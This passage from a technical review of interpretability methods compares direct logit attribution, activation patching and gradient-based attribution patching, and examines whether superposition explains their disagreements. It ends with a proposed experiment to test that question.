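- Noising and denoising should both be part of the comparison, along with some joint patches, so that AND gates and OR gates do not pass for unimportant components.
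- Replaced tokens are preferable to noise, and the experimenter should vary which tokens they replace.
- Attention patterns and activations in the patched runs should resemble those on natural prompts. Where they do not, the experimenter needs to check whether the departure affects the output.
- Correlations within narrow ranges of layers should accompany the overall figure, since depth alone can produce a negative one, as it may have done in the reward models.
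- Each ranking should be compared with itself on separate halves of the prompts. If the halves correlate at 0.5 for patching and 0.9 for projections, two methods with the same underlying order would correlate at only about √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67.

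## Linear estimates that include the later layers

DLA is linear and omits everything that later layers do with a component's output. Either property could cause it to misrank components. Researchers can find out which one does by testing a score that is linear but includes the later layers. If that score recovers the ranking that patching gives, without splitting any component's output into features, then much of the disagreement between DLA and patching comes from omitting the later layers rather than from linearity.

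### Replacing the output direction with a gradient

Let F(c) be the output score when a component writes c and all later components respond to it. Patching in c′ changes the score by F(c′) − F(c). For a small change,

F(c′) − F(c) ≈ g · (c′ − c)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the component's output. Each entry of g is the rate at which the score changes as that entry of the output changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using the right-hand side as an estimate of the patch. Activation patching performs the intervention, while attribution patching only estimates its result.

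DLA with matched baselines is w·(c′ − c)/σ, which has the same form. The two methods differ only in the vector they project onto. DLA uses w/σ for every component. The gradient g is w/σ plus a term for every route through later components, so g varies with layer, token position and prompt.

In the earlier two-component example, A writes (1, 2), B reads the second entry y and writes (1.5y, 0), and the score is the first entry. DLA projects A's output onto (1, 0) and gets 1. But raising y by one unit adds 1.5 to the score through B, so the gradient is (1, 1.5). Projecting A's output onto this gradient gives 1 + 3 = 4, which is A's total effect. If a later component cancels 90% of a writer's output, the gradient along w is 0.1 instead of 1, so the projection again gives the total effect.

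Attribution patching also gives the same results as single patches on the AND and OR gates. With both inputs at 1, the slope in a is 1 for the AND gate, ReLU(a + c − 1), and 0 for the OR gate, min(1, a + c), which matches the effects of noising a. With both inputs at 0, the slopes are 0 and 1, which matches the effects of denoising a. The estimate therefore misses the same inputs that the corresponding patch misses. Nanda similarly argues that neither a linear estimate nor patching one activation at a time can detect features that matter only in combination.

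These estimates don't require a list of features. In the example where component D wrote an unrelated feature that overlapped by −0.2 with a direction B was reading, DLA gave D a score of 0, but D's total effect was −0.2. The gradient also gives −0.2, because it includes B's response to whatever lies along that direction. A close match between attribution patching and patching would therefore show that one can rank components correctly without separating superposed features, though superposition could still influence how the later layers respond.

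Attribution patching covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching.

### Where the gradient is accurate

On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that attribution patching approximated activation patching well for the outputs of individual heads, whole attention layers, and MLP layers after the first, but badly for the first MLP layer and the entire residual stream.

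Normalisation explains part of the failure on the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two entries, normalisation divides it by its length, and the score is the first entry of the result. Replacing (10, 0) with (0, 10) lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (10, 0) is zero, because lengthening the vector changes nothing after normalisation and a small sideways step barely changes the first entry. Attribution patching therefore predicts no change. Holding the length fixed at 10, as DLA does, gives (0 − 10)/10 = −1, which is correct. For this reason, Nanda suggests treating the normalisation scale as a constant, provided the model does not use normalisation as part of its computation.

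Backup heads caused a different error. When an experimenter fully patches a name mover, the backups respond in a way that nearly cancels the effect, but they may not cancel the effect of a very small change. The gradient can therefore make a redundant head look important even though patching it alone changes little. Nanda considers this useful in an exploratory tool because the head takes part in the task.

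In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored single neurons, and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, separately at each token position. They wanted to find the units with the largest patching effects in as few forward passes as possible, so they ranked all the units by the estimate and then patched the top ones to check them. Attribution patching clearly outperformed the alternatives, including patching random subsets and patching blocks of units together. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts.

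Kramár and colleagues also report the ratio of direct to total effect for the neurons of the 12-billion-parameter model on a factual prompt. The median over all neurons was 0. DLA would therefore give at least half of them a score of exactly zero, mainly because they write at earlier positions, and no correction for superposition could rank those neurons.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

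Kramár and colleagues traced the most serious misses of attribution patching to two causes. The first is saturation, where a nonlinear function is so flat that its slope poorly predicts the effect of larger changes. In the earlier example of a head choosing between two positions, attention scores of 8 and 0 gave the first position a weight of 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to the first score is about 0.0003. If patching the query lowers that score from 8 to 0, the weight falls by 0.5. The linear estimate is a fall of 8 × 0.0003, or about 0.003, which is nearly 200 times too small. If patching instead raises the score from 0 to 8, the starting slope is 0.25 and the linear estimate is a rise of 2, although no weight can exceed 1.

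Saturation affects queries and keys most, because they feed directly into the softmax. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the later computation. In the example, this multiplies the true change of −0.5 by the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight. Recomputing the softmax for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it removed most of the large misses among attention units on the factual prompt.

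The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.992 = 0.008, which is 25 times too small, and the component drops from the top of the ranking.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues run the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves a value of 5, so the average can no longer be close to zero. The extra passes take more compute, and the average is a less exact estimate of the effect's size.

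Three neurons benefited most from this correction. Their direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. Direct and indirect effects clearly cancelled in the first two, so DLA would greatly overstate the result of patching them. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation can therefore make DLA overstate an effect and the uncorrected linear estimate understate it.

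Kramár and colleagues measured how well the estimates rank effects, not how accurately they give the effects' sizes. They are also unsure that attribution patching works for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding a second-order term to correct for curvature, which a single slope leaves out.

### Averaged gradients and relevance rules

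Multiplying the average slope between two points by the distance between them gives the exact change in output, whereas the slope at a single point can mislead. In the attention example, the average slope between scores of 8 and 0 is 0.5/8, and multiplying it by 8 gives the correct change of 0.5. Integrated gradients estimates the average slope by averaging the gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted values, then multiplies it by the full difference.

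Interpolating each component's activation separately would be exact, but it would require separate runs for each component and so lose the reduction in compute. The usual versions therefore change many activations together. *MIB* (2025) describes one version that interpolates the input embeddings and another that interpolates internal activations. With Z steps and L layers, the number of forward passes grows in proportion to Z for the first and Z × L for the second.

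Interpolating everything together also changes what the score measures. As both inputs of the AND gate fall from 1 to 0, the slope in each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. For the OR gate, the slope is 0 and then 1. Averaging over the path therefore gives each input a score of 0.5 in either gate, whereas noising one input gives 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate. The average is a worse estimate of a single patch here than the plain gradient, but it is better suited to finding a set of components that work together, because it gives both inputs of the OR gate a nonzero score.

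Many relevance rules replace the slope of a nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. For example, GELU has a minimum at an input near −0.75, where its output is about −0.17 and its slope is zero. The gradient therefore implies that setting the input to zero would have no effect. The ratio is 0.17/0.75, or about 0.23. Multiplying it by the input change of 0.75 gives 0.17, which is exactly how much the output changes, because GELU(0) = 0.

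*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with such relevance values. It compares both methods with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. The relevance version's results were closer to those of activation patching, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where Nanda had found problems with the plain gradient. Both methods are linear in the component's output and neither separates features, so the improvement comes from a better description of the later layers.

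### Comparing methods by the circuits they find

The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether the highest-ranked parts of a network form a circuit that can perform a task. An analyst keeps those parts, replaces the rest, and repeats the test at several circuit sizes. CMD measures the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so lower is better. CPR is higher for circuits that retain or exceed the full model's performance.

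The benchmark covers scores for components and for the connections between them. For a connection, the estimate multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) calls the two versions node and edge attribution patching.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.1:

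| Method | Replacement value | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Activation from a counterfactual prompt | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching | Mean activation | 0.15 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | Activation from a counterfactual prompt | 0.41 |

Changing the replacement value almost doubles the distance. Scoring whole components is about five times worse than scoring connections, even though it uses the more elaborate gradient. A component can have several functions, but a circuit built from components has to keep or remove all of a component's connections together.

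*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compares the two forms of integrated gradients by CPR. The version that interpolates inputs scored higher in ten of twelve settings, the same in one and lower in one, although it needs far fewer passes.

These results help in choosing a method for finding circuits, but they give little evidence of how much better the methods are than DLA. The interaction-aware study does not include DLA among the methods it takes from the benchmark, and a method can find a good circuit without ranking the circuit's parts correctly.

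### The tuned lens as a learned correction

Belrose and colleagues, whose tests of the logit lens came up earlier, correct for the later layers by training. Their tuned lens adds a matrix A and a vector b at each layer and reads the stream h as

prediction = unembedding applied to the normalised vector (Ah + b)

Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts A and b so that the prediction at that layer matches the model's final output as closely as possible over a large body of text. The matrix can compensate for features that change direction between layers. It can also discount anything that later layers reliably remove, such as the constant push towards "bottom" from the head that Janiak and colleagues studied.

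An analyst can apply the same matrix A to a component's output c and project the result, Ac, onto w. This gives a form of DLA that takes into account the average behaviour of the later layers, whereas the gradient describes their behaviour on one prompt.

But the lens learns from correlations, which need not match the effect of an intervention. Suppose that in the two-component example, A always writes some multiple of (1, 2), so the final score is four times that multiple. A lens with weights (1, 1.5) on the two entries predicts the score perfectly, but so does one with weights (4, 0). If an experimenter raised only the first entry by 1, the score would rise by 1, but the second lens would predict a rise of 4. A tuned lens also reads each token position separately, so like DLA it gives no credit to components at earlier positions.

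### Sending the output direction backwards through 1,024 heads

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also replaces DLA's fixed direction with one that accounts for the later layers. The method starts with the answer token's output direction as the target and moves backwards. At each layer, it adds the directions that the layer would turn into the current target. A component's score is the projection of its output onto the target at its own layer. For the last layer, this is the same as DLA.

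In the models Jantsch and colleagues focus on, each MLP neuron multiplies two values, and each attention head combines queries, keys and values. Their method gives the routes through these inputs weights that add up to 1, so that the target does not grow at every step. By default, half the weight goes to what a layer passes on and half to the gates, queries and keys that control it. These weights are chosen rather than derived from calculus, so a score may not equal a total effect even in a linear network.

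They compared the scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 IOI prompts:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation over all heads | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation over heads with a real causal effect | 0.905 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.80 |
| Shared heads among the top 20 of each ranking | 14 |

Jantsch and colleagues attribute the low overall correlation to the roughly 900 heads that had a negligible effect when patched. If two rankings agreed perfectly on the other 124 heads and placed the 900 in unrelated orders, the overall correlation would be 1 − (900/1,024)³, or about 0.32. A correlation of 0.39 is therefore compatible with close agreement on every head that matters. A low correlation for DLA over all of a model's components may likewise mostly reflect the order of components that do nothing on the task.

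The correlation of 0.905 is less impressive than it looks. It covers heads that Jantsch and colleagues selected by their patching effects, which an analyst would not know in advance. The two methods also agreed on the sign of all these effects. If half the effects were positive and half negative, agreement on sign alone would give a signed rank correlation of about 0.75, even with a random order within each half. The top-20 lists also differ in six heads, so the linear estimate does not always identify the most important ones.

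Jantsch and colleagues did not score the same heads by DLA, so their experiment shows that a linear estimate can come close to patching, but not how much of the gain comes from including later layers. Their ablation tests also leave some doubt about the estimate's advantage over attribution patching. The tests used a combined measure of how much the top-ranked components restore and how much removing them destroys. On IOI, the linear estimate scored 86.9, attribution patching 84.4, and a ranking of heads by activation size alone 92.9. On factual prompts, the scores were 123.5, 81.4 and 92.8, respectively.

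In another of their tests, component scores on factual prompts were best when about 80% of the weight went to gates, queries and keys, which DLA leaves out. This suggests that a good estimate has to include them.

### Strength of connection and ablation damage

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) measures how strongly later layers read each component. For a later MLP layer, the score is the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs. For a later attention head, it is how much the component's contribution to the attention scores varies between positions, since a constant added to all the scores cancels in the softmax. Summing over all later layers gives each component one total for MLP layers and one for attention.

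They then removed the component's output from the input of every later MLP layer, or of every later attention layer, and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The output still reached the unembedding through the residual stream, so the rise came entirely from indirect effects, and DLA would have predicted no rise.

In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.86 to 0.96 for the MLP connections and 0.72 to 0.86 for the attention connections. Comparing components within a layer rules out depth as the cause of the correlation, but the test was still fairly easy because Chen, Plaat and van Stein chose only five components per layer, spread over the range of scores. With five items, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

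These scores contain no output direction, so they do not indicate whether a component helps or harms a particular answer. But they show that a linear measure of what later layers read can predict much of the indirect damage that DLA omits.

To attribute particular answers, Chen, Plaat and van Stein use a different score, which starts from each component's DLA term and passes that credit back to the components that supplied its inputs. Attribution graphs work similarly, but with learned features. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, an S-inhibition head was typically the top source of the name movers' queries among heads above the first layer. DLA assigns these heads almost no credit, but tracing credit back through the later steps was enough to recover them without separating features.

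The baseline distorts the credit. Heads in the first layer received a lot of it on every prompt, including control prompts in which no name was repeated. With those heads included, the S-inhibition head's median rank fell from 1 to 3. On the control prompts, the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer heads appeared almost as often as before. Chen, Plaat and van Stein compare the first-layer heads to a constant bias. Matched baselines would remove such a constant from these scores, as they do from DLA.

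### How far the local linear range extends

All gradient estimates assume that the change is small enough for the model's response to be approximately linear. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested this in GPT-2-style models on a prompt that listed countries and their capitals and ended in "The capital of Spain is". They added vectors of increasing length to the residual stream and recorded the logit of "Madrid" minus that of "London". At the final token after layer 7, the response mostly stayed within 20% of a straight line over the range they show. Adding two vectors together gave nearly the sum of their separate effects, also with an error mostly below 20%.

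An error of that size doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If every true effect lies between 0.8 and 1.2 times its estimate, two components keep their order whenever one estimate is more than 1.5 times the other. Patching effects often differ by far more than this, so a rough linear estimate can identify the most important components even if it misorders components of similar strength.

But the linear range depends on the layer and token. Some other combinations of layer and token gave good predictions, some gave mixed ones, and at least one departed strongly from the line. The experimenters also chose the vectors they added, whereas a patch replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. Such a patch may fall outside the linear range, so each component has to be checked, and the simplest check is to run the patch for the top-ranked components.

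## Evidence on whether superposition is the cause

The success of gradient estimates suggests that omitting the later layers causes much of the misranking, but superposition could still affect how those layers respond. Researchers can test for its influence more directly by measuring incidental projections in trained models, scoring features instead of components, or studying networks that share dimensions less.

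### Components that push every token down

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits logits into very small terms. The main model has the GPT-2 Small architecture. Oskin counts every MLP neuron and each of the 64 channels of every attention head as a component, for a total of 46,080. Each component writes along a fixed direction, scaled by one number that depends on the input. Its score is that number times the direction's projection onto the output direction.

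For a typical confident prediction, the negative scores add up to about 20 times the net total. If the scores sum to 10, for example, the positive ones sum to about 210 and the negative ones to −200. The median ratio across eighteen models is seven. The number of components that seem to matter therefore depends on which total is used. The 53 highest-scoring components reach 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% of the sum of absolute values takes 23,971 components, more than half the model.

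The negative scores might come from a mechanism that rejects particular wrong answers. To test this, Oskin collected 100 pairs of positions per model that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. At the position where a token lost to the other one, Oskin divided the total negative push on it by the total positive push. The controls were another token from the model's top fifty and a random token from the vocabulary:

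| Model | Losing token | Top-fifty token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The losing token gets no special suppression. Plausible tokens have slightly lower ratios than random ones because more components push them up. In another control, Oskin shuffled the signs of the scores but kept their sizes. In the main model, it took 26% of components to reach 90% of the negative total with either the real or the shuffled signs, so the negative contributions are no more concentrated than chance. Removing the eight most negative components raised the losing token's logit by 0.3 in the main model and 1.6 in GPT-2, compared with 0.0 and 1.8 for the top-fifty token.

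### Whether the negative scores are interference

Oskin interprets the cancelling scores as a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping a superposed residual stream organised, but does not measure superposition. There is good evidence that the projections are incidental. In the first two thirds of the layers, a typical component's direction is no closer to any token's output direction than a random direction is.

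Incidental projections can occur even when a network has no more features than dimensions. Suppose a network with 768 dimensions used only 768 features, all perpendicular to one another and none aligned with the output direction for "Paris". A typical feature's overlap with that direction would be about 0.036, the same as for random directions, so the network's components would still raise and lower the "Paris" logit by many small amounts. This involves superposition in a broad sense, because the vocabulary has more output directions than the network has dimensions, but it does not show that the network's internal features also outnumber its dimensions.

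Moving information within the stream also creates cancelling scores. Suppose an early component writes a feature along d₁, which overlaps with "Paris" by 0.1, and a later layer moves the feature to another direction. The later layer has to write −d₁ as well as the new vector, and the −d₁ adds −0.1 to the "Paris" score, cancelling the earlier 0.1. This would happen even if no two features overlapped. Such cancellation may be common, since Oskin found that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for 74% of a typical layer's update, measured by length (about 55% by squared length).

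Much of the cancelling total does not depend on the prompt. In the main model, about three quarters of it comes from the components' average activations, compared with half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma and Qwen. In one retrained copy of the main model, four attention channels wrote nearly the same large vectors at every position. These vectors dominated the scores, so only one or two components appeared to account for each prediction. Subtracting every component's average raised the number of components to 94. The comparison with the controls gave the same result after this correction, so constant activations do not explain all the cancellation.

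Interference is therefore a plausible explanation for what remains, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the ordinary movement of features. Neither explains why DLA disagrees with ablation, since incidental projections add equally to direct and total effects. The disagreement is large. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their DLA scores. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, although the final normalisation may also contribute.

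Attribution also gives late layers too much credit. Direct contributions in the later half of the main model are about twice those in the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 components changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. Attribution was somewhat more accurate for single components, whose share of the score had a correlation of 0.60 with the damage from deleting them, but that figure covers only components that already score highly on some prediction.

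### From components to features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from learned directions:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is one feature's direction. In the version that Bereska and colleagues use, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total activation strength, which keeps most features inactive. A transcoder has the same form but takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. Each transcoder feature has an input direction and an output direction, so it can stand in for part of the layer's computation.

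*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) builds a replacement model by substituting transcoders for the MLP layers, in a version whose features can write to several later layers. It then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt, with nodes for the input tokens, active features and output logits. To make the connections linear, the method freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation scales. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a model that is locally linear around the prompt. The influence of one feature on another is then

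influence = strength of the source × (its written direction · the direction that the target reads)

with the written direction first passed through any frozen attention heads on the way. If the source has strength 2 and the dot product is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the target's input. A feature's influence on a logit, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines it, includes the routes through later features.

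*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the influences are exact for the frozen model but omit a feature's effect on attention patterns. A graph with frozen attention would therefore miss the main way the S-inhibition heads act in the IOI circuit, even if its features were perfect. It would also have no node for a backup feature that is inactive on the prompt, because the graph includes only active features.

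### Whether feature scores predict interventions better

Suppose a component writes two features, one of which adds 1 to the logit while the other subtracts 0.8. DLA gives the component a score of 0.2, which can be split by feature into 1 and −0.8. The split describes the component better, but it cannot change the component's rank, because the parts still add up to 0.2. It could improve predictions only for experiments that change one feature and leave the other alone.

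Even if superposition is not the cause, an attribution graph may predict interventions better than DLA because it follows effects through later layers. Attribution patching also follows these effects, but it doesn't separate features. A fair test of superposition would therefore compare a feature-level graph with a gradient score for whole components, such as attribution patching, on the same model and prompts. It is not clear whether anyone has made this comparison.

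*DifFRACT* (2026) provides a way to test how well a graph of features predicts the effects of ablation, applied to a transformer that generates images. It takes the top 30 features in a graph, ablates each one in the original model, and records how much each of the other 29 changes. This gives 870 measured effects to compare with the influences in the graph. Repeating the procedure with attention heads and MLP layers, using their gradients as scores, would show whether ablation effects are easier to predict for features than for these components.

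The outcome could depend on the dictionary, the list of features that the transcoder learns. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. The number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, and further checks indicated that the larger dictionaries mostly split broad features into narrow ones. If a feature with an average score of 1 splits into ten, each active on a tenth of the prompts, each of the ten has an average score of 0.1. Choosing a larger dictionary can therefore change a feature's rank.

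### What the error terms carry

Transcoders do not reproduce their layers' outputs exactly, so an attribution graph includes error nodes, each equal to a layer's real output minus the transcoder's output. Error nodes influence later features and logits, but the graph does not show what produced them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) used ten samples to measure the effect of removing the error nodes. It measured KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. The divergence averaged 0.0014 with the error nodes and 46.96 without them. The first figure has to be close to zero because the error nodes restore each layer's original output. The second is so large that the two models' predictions have almost nothing in common.

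The same work describes the errors as nonlinear residuals that the transcoder features cannot express, but the test does not establish this. Errors from missing features and inaccurate directions would also end up in the error nodes, and small errors in early layers can give later layers inputs they don't normally receive.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) replaced the activations in the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. This changed the output probabilities about three times as much as a random error did. The autoencoder's errors therefore lie in directions that matter more to the later layers than random directions do. A feature-level ranking has to leave these errors out or treat each one as a single unexplained source.

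### Modelling interactions between features

Claflin suggests that some of the error comes from the assumption that an activation is a plain sum of features. The meaning of "surprise", for example, changes when it occurs with "birthday" or with "diagnosis". Claflin therefore trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's error from its feature strengths fᵢ:

predicted error = weighted sum of the fᵢ + weighted sum of the products fᵢfⱼ

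This reduced the error by 23.4%, with 95.5% of the correction coming from the linear part and 4.5% from the products. Training the autoencoder and the correction together did better, reducing the error by 41.3% compared with the autoencoder alone. It also reduced the effect of the remaining errors on the model's output:

| Parts of the correction used | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Linear part | 50.9% |
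| Products | 8.6% |
| Both | 51.9% |

Claflin emphasises that the products alone achieve about a sixth of the full improvement with 3% of the parameters. But they add only one percentage point to what the linear part achieves. The linear part is a weighted sum of features, like the autoencoder's own reconstruction, so most of the gain is compatible with linear superposition and a better set of directions.

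Claflin also amplified or suppressed one interaction feature and measured the logits of words that were formal or casual, and emotional or neutral. The effect of one quality depended on the other (p = 0.027). This evidence is modest because Claflin had picked the feature out of 7,500 for its strong response to the same two qualities.

A DLA score would still be a valid measure of direct effect even if interactions of this kind were strong, because a vector whose length depends on f₁f₂ adds to the residual stream like any other vector.

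### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network whose features need less separation afterward. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, does this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero. Pruning such a model to the parts needed for a simple task left circuits about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss. Ablating only those parts severely impaired performance on the task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

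Greater weight sparsity also made the activations in the residual stream sparser. This is consistent with features sharing fewer dimensions, but activation sparsity does not measure how much the features' directions overlap. Removing connections also removes indirect routes and redundant paths, and losing either could make circuits smaller.

A small circuit also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. The AND gate discussed earlier has only three components and no overlapping features, yet DLA gives two of them a score of zero. Learning anything about misranking would require comparing DLA with patching in both sparse and dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that single weights are much easier to interpret in sparse models. It examines, among other models, a sparse and a dense transformer trained on the same collection of simple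 stories, which would suit this comparison.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Bushnaq and colleagues use parameter decomposition to divide the weights of a dense model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads the incoming activations along one direction and writes along another. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can represent computations in superposition. They train the decomposition so that the model needs as few pieces as possible at each token position.

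A separate network estimates the causal importance of each piece on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing the piece, along with any combination of other unimportant pieces, should not change the output. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces were in use overall, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each position.

The method also gives each piece a linear score, which measures how strongly the current activations line up with the direction that the piece reads. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many pieces to have a high linear score but low causal importance, partly because superposition makes unrelated features overlap with that direction. They add that later parts of the model may suppress a piece's effect, but they do not measure how much each reason contributes. Unlike DLA, the linear score does not involve the output direction.

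The causal importance values are only approximately right. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0.1 raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.95, which the original model reached after 11% of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing all the weight matrices gives a KL divergence of 67.2.

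Interference could produce this pattern. Suppose 100 unimportant pieces each change a logit by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Removing them all leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only the half that push upwards lowers it by 5. The same damage would occur if the importance network had wrongly scored some useful pieces as unimportant.

In the decomposition of the second attention layer, the pieces that form queries and keys typically have weights in all six heads. If several heads share a computation, DLA divides the credit among them, so each head may rank low even though the computation matters. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the spread of weights alone weak evidence that heads share a computation. They also reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that perform more computations than there are heads sharing them, which may not be true here.

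### The experiment that is missing

Researchers do not appear to have run the most direct test, which would vary superposition while holding depth and task fixed and measure how well DLA agrees with patching. Small transformers would suit it best, because the experimenter can choose the features. One possible design has four steps:

1. Train transformers of the same depth and width on the same task. In some, fix the directions of the input features so that they are perpendicular. In others, pack them into progressively fewer dimensions of the stream. Compare only networks that reach similar accuracy.
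2. Measure the overlap between features in every layer, since training may separate features that start close together.
3. Rank the components by DLA and by patching, with matched baselines, and patch direct paths and pairs of components as well.
4. Rank them again by a gradient estimate.

The possible results would support different explanations:

| As superposition increases | Most likely explanation |
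|---|---|
| DLA agrees well with patching at first, then less and less | Superposition causes misranking by changing what later components do |
| DLA agrees poorly from the start and hardly changes | Indirect effects or redundancy, which the joint patches can tell apart |
| DLA gets worse but the gradient estimate stays accurate | Superposition increases indirect effects, but they remain close to linear |
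| Both get worse | Superposition makes later components respond less linearly, or in a more redundant way |

For features that the experimenter does not know in advance, Bereska and colleagues offer a measure. They take each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and compute

ψ = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ) / number of neurons

The measure ψ is 2.5 for five equally active features in two neurons, and values above 1 indicate superposition. In toy models, ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. In a large model, any errors in the autoencoder would also affect ψ.

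How superposition is varied matters more than how it is measured. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduces their measure of superposition, but Wang and colleagues suspected that it also encourages backup heads, which might change redundancy at the same time. Narrowing the residual stream could lead to more erasure, and making the weights sparse removes indirect routes. Fixing the directions of the input features avoids these side effects at the start of training, though later layers could still develop different circuits in response. An experiment would therefore need to train networks from several random initializations at each level of superposition, and check that the ratio of direct to total effects in the uncrowded networks is stable across initializations.
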